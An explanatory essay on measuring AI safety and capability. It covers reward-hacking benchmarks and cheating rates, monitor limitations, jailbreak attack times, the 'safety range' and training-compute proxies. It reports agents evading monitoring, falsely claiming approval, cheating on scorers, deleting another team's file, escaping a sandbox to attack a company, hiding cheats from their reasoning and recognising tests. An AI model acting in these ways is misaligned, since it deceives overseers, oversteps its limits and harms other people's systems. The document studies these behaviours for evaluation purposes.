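Most AI safety tests are far smaller. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. The lowest exploit rate was 0%. A model with no failures in 300 runs could still have a true failure rate of 1%, which would mean one failure a day on average at a company that gives it 100 tasks a day.

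The limit also applies only to use that resembles the tests. Suppose the tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails on one in 100 of those requests. Its real failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit that three million tests without a failure seemed to establish.

Records of real use avoid much of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of two behaviours, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. With this many sessions, the sampling error on a 2% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points. The larger uncertainties are whether the sessions are typical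 of other users and what counts as "severe". Developers can collect such records only once people are using a system, which is too late if a harm must not happen even once.

### Harms that have never happened

The reader who preferred logarithmic odds also objected that probabilities make sense for repeated events, where people care about the proportion that go wrong, but not for human extinction. Nuclear engineers faced a milder version of this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* recounts how Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led an effort to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident when none had ever occurred. In his method, probabilistic risk assessment, engineers identify the chains of component failures that could lead to a disaster and calculate the probability of each.

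Engineers need far fewer tests to check the parts separately than to check the whole system. If an AI system has three safeguards that each fail one time in 100, and they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a million. About 300 tests of each safeguard without a failure, or 900 in total, would support the one-in-100 figure for all three. Supporting the one-in-a-million figure by testing the whole system would take about three million.

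How often two safeguards both fail depends on whether their failures are independent. If two AI monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past both. If half of what the first monitor misses also gets past the second, perhaps because the same company trained both on similar data, one in 200 gets past both.

Agents that work together are not independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat,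 34% of agents still cheated. A failure rate measured on single agents can therefore greatly underestimate the rate for a team, where failures come in clusters.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

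| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.2 |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's estimate. Repeating a scenario five times shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how the model would behave in situations outside the set. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real work, a model that behaved well in all of them might still cheat in up to 11% of situations.

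The rates are also much higher than would be acceptable in aviation, although the comparison is loose. Gray Swan designs its scenarios to give agents an opportunity to cheat, and many ordinary tasks offer none. If one ordinary task in 100 offered such an opportunity, a model that cheated in 4.1% of those cases would cheat in about one task in 2,400.

Models rank differently depending on which harm is measured. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents read email from strangers may therefore prefer a different model from one whose agents work only on its own code. Combining the results into one safety score would mean deciding how many cases of cheating are as bad as one successful injection. Expressing every harm in dollars or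 lives would settle that, but somebody would have to estimate the damage from each kind of failure.

### Finding and weighing the failures

Failures can be counted only if someone notices them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because the audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing. Still, a buyer who saw only the lowest figure would think the risk much smaller than one who saw only the highest.

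NIST, the US standards agency, describes its cheating counts as detections by its current tool, which may miss cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds for the same reason. So a developer could lower its published failure rate by using a worse detector.

A model's failure rate also depends on its instructions, just as its capability score depends on the set-up. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still obtained passes by cheating, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

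A simple count also leaves out how much damage each failure does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. Faisal describes a severe case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A simple count would record deleting another team's file and breaking into another company as one failure each. If the failure rate stays at 1% while the average damage per failure rises from $100 to $10,000, the expected damage per use rises from $1 to $100.

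### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Many safety benchmarks score answers to questions about truth, ethics or bias rather than counting harmful events, and a model may do well on them simply because it knows more. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this across dozens of models. They calculated a capability score for each model from its results on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

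Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and also with training compute. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Scores did not follow this pattern on measures of social bias or on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which an agent can win by deceiving or harming others. On WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe because they have more of that knowledge.

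Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even when scores correlate strongly with capability, since a model that knows more may repeat fewer misconceptions. But a developer cannot credit its safety research with a gain that any larger model would have made. If a new model scores ten points higher on a truthfulness benchmark, and models with the same increase in capability usually gain nine, only about one point could be due to anything else the developer did.

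The correlation describes one group of models at one time, and it may not hold for the agents of 2026. Gray Swan's results suggest that cheating depends partly on something other than capability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index, but Fable cheated about five times as often. But Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better training against cheating could explain this, but so could greater ability, since an agent that can do a task honestly has less need to cheat. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare equally capable models that had different safety training.

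### Better scores without better safety

A safety score can also improve because failures become harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which the pressure against taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in that reasoning during the run, so anyone who judged the model by what it wrote would have seen a large improvement.

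In the model's solutions, however, features associated with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats rose in line with those features, for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its cheats less often, although it comes from a small run that was not part of any released model.

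A model that can recognise tests creates a similar problem. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails 5% of the time in the other tests and in real use. Its measured failure rate is 1%, while its users experience 5%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.25%, but users still experience 5%. Running millions more tests would make the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate users experience.

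Models sometimes recognise tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. The incident shows that a model can identify a test and use that knowledge to cheat, but not that it behaves more safely whenever it thinks someone is watching.

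Researchers now measure whether models recognise evaluations as well as how they behave in them. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses an AI grader to record how often a Gemini model makes the wrong decision in a moral dilemma and how often it seems aware that it is being evaluated. Evaluators can then check whether the model does better when it seems aware. This check works only if awareness leaves visible signs, and Google's result shows that training can remove such signs from a model's reasoning without removing the behaviour behind them.

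### Low risk because of limited capability

No one can collect a failure rate for catastrophic harms, so developers write arguments that the risk is low. Anthropic (2025) argued this for two of its models, partly on the grounds that they were weak at deception on complex tasks and had little ability to reason subtly about evaluations. It concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

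Those grounds weaken as models improve. In March 2026, METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again generally agreed that the risk was low. But *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a summary of that review, lists METR's concerns, including that the model's ability to recognize tests might weaken the evidence about its alignment, meaning how far its aims match its developer's.

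*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* outlines the risk report that Anthropic published in August, which analyses misalignment, automated research and weapons separately. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public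 evidence suggested.

One can see why the reason matters by splitting the risk into three parts:

chance of harm = chance the model attempts it × chance it is able to succeed × chance the safeguards miss it

Here the second factor is the chance that the model succeeds if nothing stops it, and the third is the chance that nothing stops it. With illustrative values of one in 1,000, one in 1,000 and one in ten, the chance of harm is one in ten million. If the next model could succeed half the time, the chance of harm would rise 500-fold, to one in 20,000, although the model would be no more inclined to cause harm and the safeguards would work just as well. In practice, the safeguards would probably work less well, because a more capable model is better at evading them.

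The overall probability of harm is still what the public cares about, and a weak model with poor safeguards can be safer than a strong one with good safeguards. But that probability depends partly on capability, so to tell whether safety work is making progress, evaluators have to estimate the first and third factors separately or compare systems at the same capability level. A developer that relies on a model's limited capability for safety has to reassess the model whenever its capability rises, including when users give it better tools.

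## Can safety be measured by what it withstands?

Failure rates are more useful when failures happen by chance than when someone is trying to cause them. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all but one of a million possible wordings. An attacker who finds that wording can use it every time, so the low failure rate means little. People who design locks and codes therefore measure how much work it takes an attacker to get past them.

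### Bits of security and minutes of drilling

Cryptographers measure this work in bits of security. NIST's glossary entry *security strength* defines the measure by the number of operations needed to break a system. A strength of b bits means about 2^b operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. A computer that performs a billion operations a second would take about 18 minutes to break a 40-bit system and about 38 million years to break an 80-bit one. Even 80 bits is now too few, because an attacker can use many computers, each much faster than this one.

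The number of bits of security depends on the best known attack as well as the length of the key. According to AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths*, the standard cipher AES-128 has a 128-bit key and provides 128 bits of security, but RSA-1024 has a 1,024-bit key and provides only 80. Attackers can break RSA by factoring, or finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key, which takes far fewer operations than trying every possible key.

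Safes are rated by how many minutes they resist an attack. A TL-15 safe resists tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes a test in which two skilled attackers study the manufacturer's drawings, then try to open the door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. The clock runs only while they are using their tools, so a real burglary would take longer. The class also specifies the kind of attack. In the UL (2009) standard, a TL-15 rating covers only the door and front face, while the highest class covers attacks on the whole safe with tools, torches and explosives.

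### Expert hours against AI safeguards

The closest equivalent for AI is the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak, an attack that makes a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, which is about 40 times as much work, or 5.3 extra bits.

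The comparison shows that developers can make attacks much harder, but it covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives attack times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined.

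Resistance to attack does not simply rise with capability, as scores on many safety benchmarks do. Using data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between models' scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, and how often attacks on them succeeded (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences between models mainly to how much work developers put into defending them. An evaluator who measures attack time is therefore less likely to mistake a gain in capability for a gain in safety.

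Expert hours differ from the other two units in one important way. Minutes on a safe and bits of security measure the work of carrying out an attack, and the attacker has to repeat that work for each new safe or key. The AI figure mostly measures the work of discovering an attack, which someone has to do only once:

| Protection | Unit | Work to break the first one | Work to break the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
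| Safe | Minutes of tool use | The rated time or more | About the same |
| Cipher | Bits (doublings of the number of operations) | 2^b operations | About the same |
| AI safeguards | Hours of expert work | Hours to find a jailbreak | Minutes, if the jailbreak still works |

The ten-minute result illustrates the last row, because the testers used a weakness that was already public. Once someone publishes an attack, a safeguard that took seven hours to break can be broken in ten minutes. The developer of a closed model can then block the attack, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

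It is also unclear how many hours are enough. A safe that resists attack for 30 minutes is adequate if guards arrive within ten. Similarly, seven hours may be adequate if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account within an hour, but not if the attacker can work undisturbed for a week. A novice would probably need much longer than the institute's experts. A successful jailbreak also doesn't prove that the answers are accurate or that a novice could use them.

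### When attackers become more capable

A rating based on the best known attack can fall without any change to the system. HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents designed to resist quantum computers, had withstood two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version that its designers had published as a challenge, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a loss of 26 bits, or a factor of about 67 million.

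Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But larger keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack combined well-known mathematical tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He adds that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key systems such as RSA and HAWK for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. HAWK's original rating therefore partly reflected how little work had gone into attacking it.

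RSA shows two other ways protection can weaken. The first is that computing becomes cheaper or easier to use. In September 2026, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit RSA number, equivalent to 74 bits of security according to *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced that an 896-bit number had been factored with Claude's help. In both cases, AI agents adapted existing software to run on idle graphics processors. This did not require a large drop in the number of operations needed, because the operations had become affordable. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, used a desktop computer to factor a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser had relied on in 1999 to check the identity of websites.

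Someone may also find a route that the rating did not cover. A burglar can cut through the back of a TL-15 safe, for example, which the testers did not examine. RSA's ratings measure the effort of factoring the key, but Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) reports a way to forge signatures without factoring, which needs far less computing. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the effort needed both to forge signatures and to factor keys for 1,024-bit RSA. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks.

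Some ratings hold up when AI attacks a system. Mythos also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack still needs about 2^89 operations and doesn't work on the full cipher.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public but "have always existed". Any rating in bits is thus an upper limit on the work an attacker needs, since there may be a better method that no one has found yet.

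Knowing how hard people have tried to break a system makes its rating more informative. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) asks AI developers to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into attacking each one. The group treats Anthropic's failure to find better attacks on one family of quantum-resistant systems as meaningful evidence that the family is secure.

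AI evaluators could do the same for safeguards by reporting the testers' experience, the tools and AI models they used, and the hours they spent without success. They would also have to repeat the test as attackers' tools improve. If an AI assistant made experts ten times faster at finding jailbreaks, a seven-hour rating would fall to 42 minutes.

### Harm without an attacker

Attack time measures only protection against deliberate misuse. No attacker directed the agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file to free up space. A model could resist jailbreaks for 100 hours and still delete a file that way during ordinary work.

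Evaluators can extend the measure by treating the model itself as the attacker. For example, they could record how long an agent takes to escape from an isolated environment when told to try. But the result would depend as much on the agent as on the environment. A barrier that holds one model indefinitely might hold its successor for only an hour, so the developer needs to know how capable a model the barrier can contain.

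### The safety range

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses this idea to describe safety as a whole. Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, defines a developer's safety range as the levels of AI capability it can develop safely, and its capability frontier as the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Better safety techniques extend the range, but to keep the frontier inside it, the developer also has to judge the risks accurately and hold back when the next model would be too capable.

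The safety range puts safety and capability on the same scale. Suppose a developer can safely handle models that score up to 155 on Epoch's index, and its best model scores 150, leaving a margin of five points. If better safety techniques raise the limit to 170 but its best model reaches 180, the margin falls to minus ten. This gives "safety is falling behind capability" a clear meaning without anyone having to convert hours of attack or rates of cheating into index points.

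Some evidence suggests that safeguards have limits of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences do not improve with it, because it may handle material that a weaker monitoring model cannot understand. A monitor that is adequate for one model could therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

An ordinal scale is enough to tell whether the frontier lies inside the range, because that depends only on which of two levels is higher. Measuring the gap between them requires a scale on which differences are meaningful. Suppose a developer can safely handle models with time horizons of up to one hour, but has built one with a horizon of four hours. A year later, the two figures are four hours and ten hours. The gap has grown from three hours to six, but shrunk from 2 doublings to about 1.3, so whether safety is catching up depends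 on the scale used.

The other problems of measuring capability also apply here. A developer may be able to handle a model that is strong in mathematics but not one with the same general score that is strong in cybersecurity. A single upper limit hides this difference. A weak test set-up can also make a model appear to be inside the range when it is not. Safety plans that assign stricter safeguards to each higher tier of capability face a similar difficulty. *The Checklist*, one such plan, acknowledges that its structure assumes risk and capability rise together fairly predictably.

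The safety range also requires a decision about how much risk counts as safe. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe rises tenfold with every ten index points, and a developer that accepts a risk of one in 1,000 sets its limit at 155. A regulator that allows only one in 100,000 would set the limit at 135 for the same models and safeguards.

### Choosing between the two

An evaluator can measure attack time directly by hiring experts and timing them. No comparable test finds the top of a safety range, so the developer has to estimate it from many kinds of evidence, including attack times. The developer may learn that an estimate was too high only after building a model it cannot control. Attack time is therefore the better basis for a contract or a regulation, such as a rule that a model must withstand 40 hours of expert attack before release.

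However, such a rule would treat all models alike. Forty hours may be more than enough for a model that provides little more information than a school textbook, but far too little for one that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Attack time doesn't measure how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. The safety range takes this into account, because a more capable model needs stronger protection to stay inside it. The range also covers harm that happens without an attacker.

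The safety range doesn't measure how much the developer spends on protection. Two companies might both handle models up to 155, though one spends $10 million on safety and the other $1 billion. The range can also shrink when other people's AI improves. If attackers gain a tool that cuts seven hours of work to 42 minutes, a model that its developer could safely offer to the public last year may no longer be safe to offer.

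## Can training compute stand in for capability?

Benchmarks, time horizons, failure rates and attack times all require a finished system to test. A developer can calculate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, before training begins. Both the European Union and California use it to decide which models need extra oversight. But training compute measures work, so it can stand in for capability only if the relationship between the two is known and stable.

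### Counting the operations

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A simple formula gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

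The other method starts from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real training runs use only part of that speed. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would need a little over eight weeks to train the 70-billion-parameter model. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for AI developers.

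Unlike Epoch's index, training compute has a true zero and a unit that doesn't change when new models appear. It also has practical advantages for regulators. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer could deliberately do badly on a benchmark to avoid regulation, but unless it finds more efficient methods, it can't cut training compute without making the model less capable. Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate, on fairly optimistic assumptions, that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

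It is not always clear which compute to count. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that laws have left out details of how to measure FLOP, which creates loopholes. When a developer uses a large model to write the training text for a small one, the small model's total is much higher if it includes the compute used to write that text. The usual formula leaves this out, along with the compute spent on research experiments.

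### From compute to capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the scale behind Epoch's index, relates a model's capability C on that scale to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

The formula uses the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures how good the training methods are. Multiplying compute by the same factor adds the same amount of capability. With the paper's average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly nine points on Epoch's index.

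Estimating k requires comparing models trained with the same methods. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope would otherwise mix the two effects. Ho and colleagues found enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. These differences matter a great deal because the slope enters an exponent. With unchanged methods, going from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take about 190 times as much compute at a slope of 0.20, and about 6,300 times as much at 0.12.

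*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured how well compute predicts scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in performance among all the models. It accounted for far more of the performance of the best model in each period, rising from 77% at the start to 88% at the end.

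The two results are compatible because of the range of compute involved. The best models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which outweighed everything else. Yet models from the same developer, released in the same period, differed 41-fold in how efficiently they used compute, even after Mertens and colleagues excluded the top and bottom tenths. By their formula, a difference that large could lead two models with identical training compute to score 50% and 78%. Compute is therefore a good guide to which of two models is better when one used 1,000 times as much as the other, but a poor guide when they used similar amounts.

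### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The line gives a way to measure it. If C stays the same while b rises by Δb, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among the most capable models, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the factor is

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

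Compute needs therefore fall about sixfold a year. Better methods account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. That is close to Heim and Koessler's figure of fourfold and the fivefold growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the largest models.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. If compute does little for capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Llama 3.1's low slope therefore implies about 20-fold a year, while the other two families imply four- or fivefold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

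Other studies also disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covered 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 and, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

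Researchers often combine compute and methods into one number, effective compute, the compute older methods would have needed for the same result. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model trained in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP relative to 2024 methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten.

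Effective compute is closer to capability than raw compute is, but it can't be counted directly, so it loses the main advantage of raw compute. To know how much better this year's methods are, researchers have to train models with them and test the results. On the fitted line, effective compute is F × e^(b/k), and capability is k times its logarithm plus a constant. Effective compute therefore contains the same information as the benchmark scale it came from, along with any faults in the benchmarks.

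### Compute-equivalent gain

The same idea can put a value on a single improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that developers had tested on different benchmarks, where five points on one might mean more than five points on another. They converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, in four steps:

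1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach this higher performance without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is how many times more training compute a model would need to match it. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a mathematics test, and 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 55%, the gain from the calculator is 5.

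Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and looked for published cases in which a small, improved model beat a larger, unimproved one. Toolformer, a model that its developers had taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5:

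| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
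| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues are not confident in the individual figures, and the last row shows a problem that better data would not fix. One technique can help as much as thousands of times more compute on one kind of task and not at all on another, so its overall gain depends on which tasks one counts. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic, whereas extra training compute usually improves performance on all kinds of tasks.

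### Gains that depend on scale

Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain both treat an improvement as a fixed multiplier. If a method is worth ten times the compute in a small training run, it should be worth ten times the compute in a large one. The most serious objection to both measures is that, for some improvements, the multiplier changes with the size of the run.

Suppose an old design halves its avoidable errors with every 1,000-fold increase in compute, a new design does so with every 100-fold increase, and the two perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP. Halving errors from there takes 10^19 FLOP with the old design and 10^18 with the new one, so the new design's compute multiplier is 10. Halving them again takes 10^22 FLOP with the old design and 10^20 with the new one, so the multiplier is 100. The multiplier grows because the developer is aiming for better performance, even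 though neither design has changed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern in the field's most important design change. They compared the transformer, on which today's language models are based, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high error level and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The team also tested transformers with most of the smaller improvements made since 2017 removed. Together, those improvements reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold, and by roughly the same factor at every scale tested.

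The overall estimate of progress depends heavily on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the methods of 2023 were about 3,360 times as efficient as those of 2012 for a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, but only about 20 times as efficient for one of 10^16 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain, without distinguishing by scale.

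The choice of the older method used for comparison matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. An analyst who reports rapid algorithmic progress may therefore be measuring little more than the growth of training runs, because an obsolete design compares worse as the runs get larger.

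These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 3,360-fold figure applies to training runs many thousands of times larger. The figure is also sensitive to small errors in the measured slopes, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for changing slopes in some versions of its analysis and found that they contributed almost nothing. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether scale makes a difference and assumed that it does not.

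*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the fixed multiplier as conclusively refuted, which is too strong a conclusion about the overall size of the effect. But the comparison between transformers and LSTMs is direct evidence that at least one major improvement depends on scale, and one such case is enough to rule out a single exchange rate between methods and compute. An effective compute of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP therefore has a definite meaning only if it is stated with a reference method and a scale, and most published figures come with neither.

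The uncertainty also affects forecasts, because if most gains appear only in large training runs, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Some experts expect that AI systems doing AI research will keep progress going without more chips. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that a sudden leap in algorithm quality would not deliver its full benefit until developers had enough compute to use the new algorithms.

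### Compute after the main training run

Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model, often by reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than 14%. They also note that later improvements can raise capability as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A count of pre-training compute can therefore include almost all the operations used in training and still miss much of what makes the model capable.

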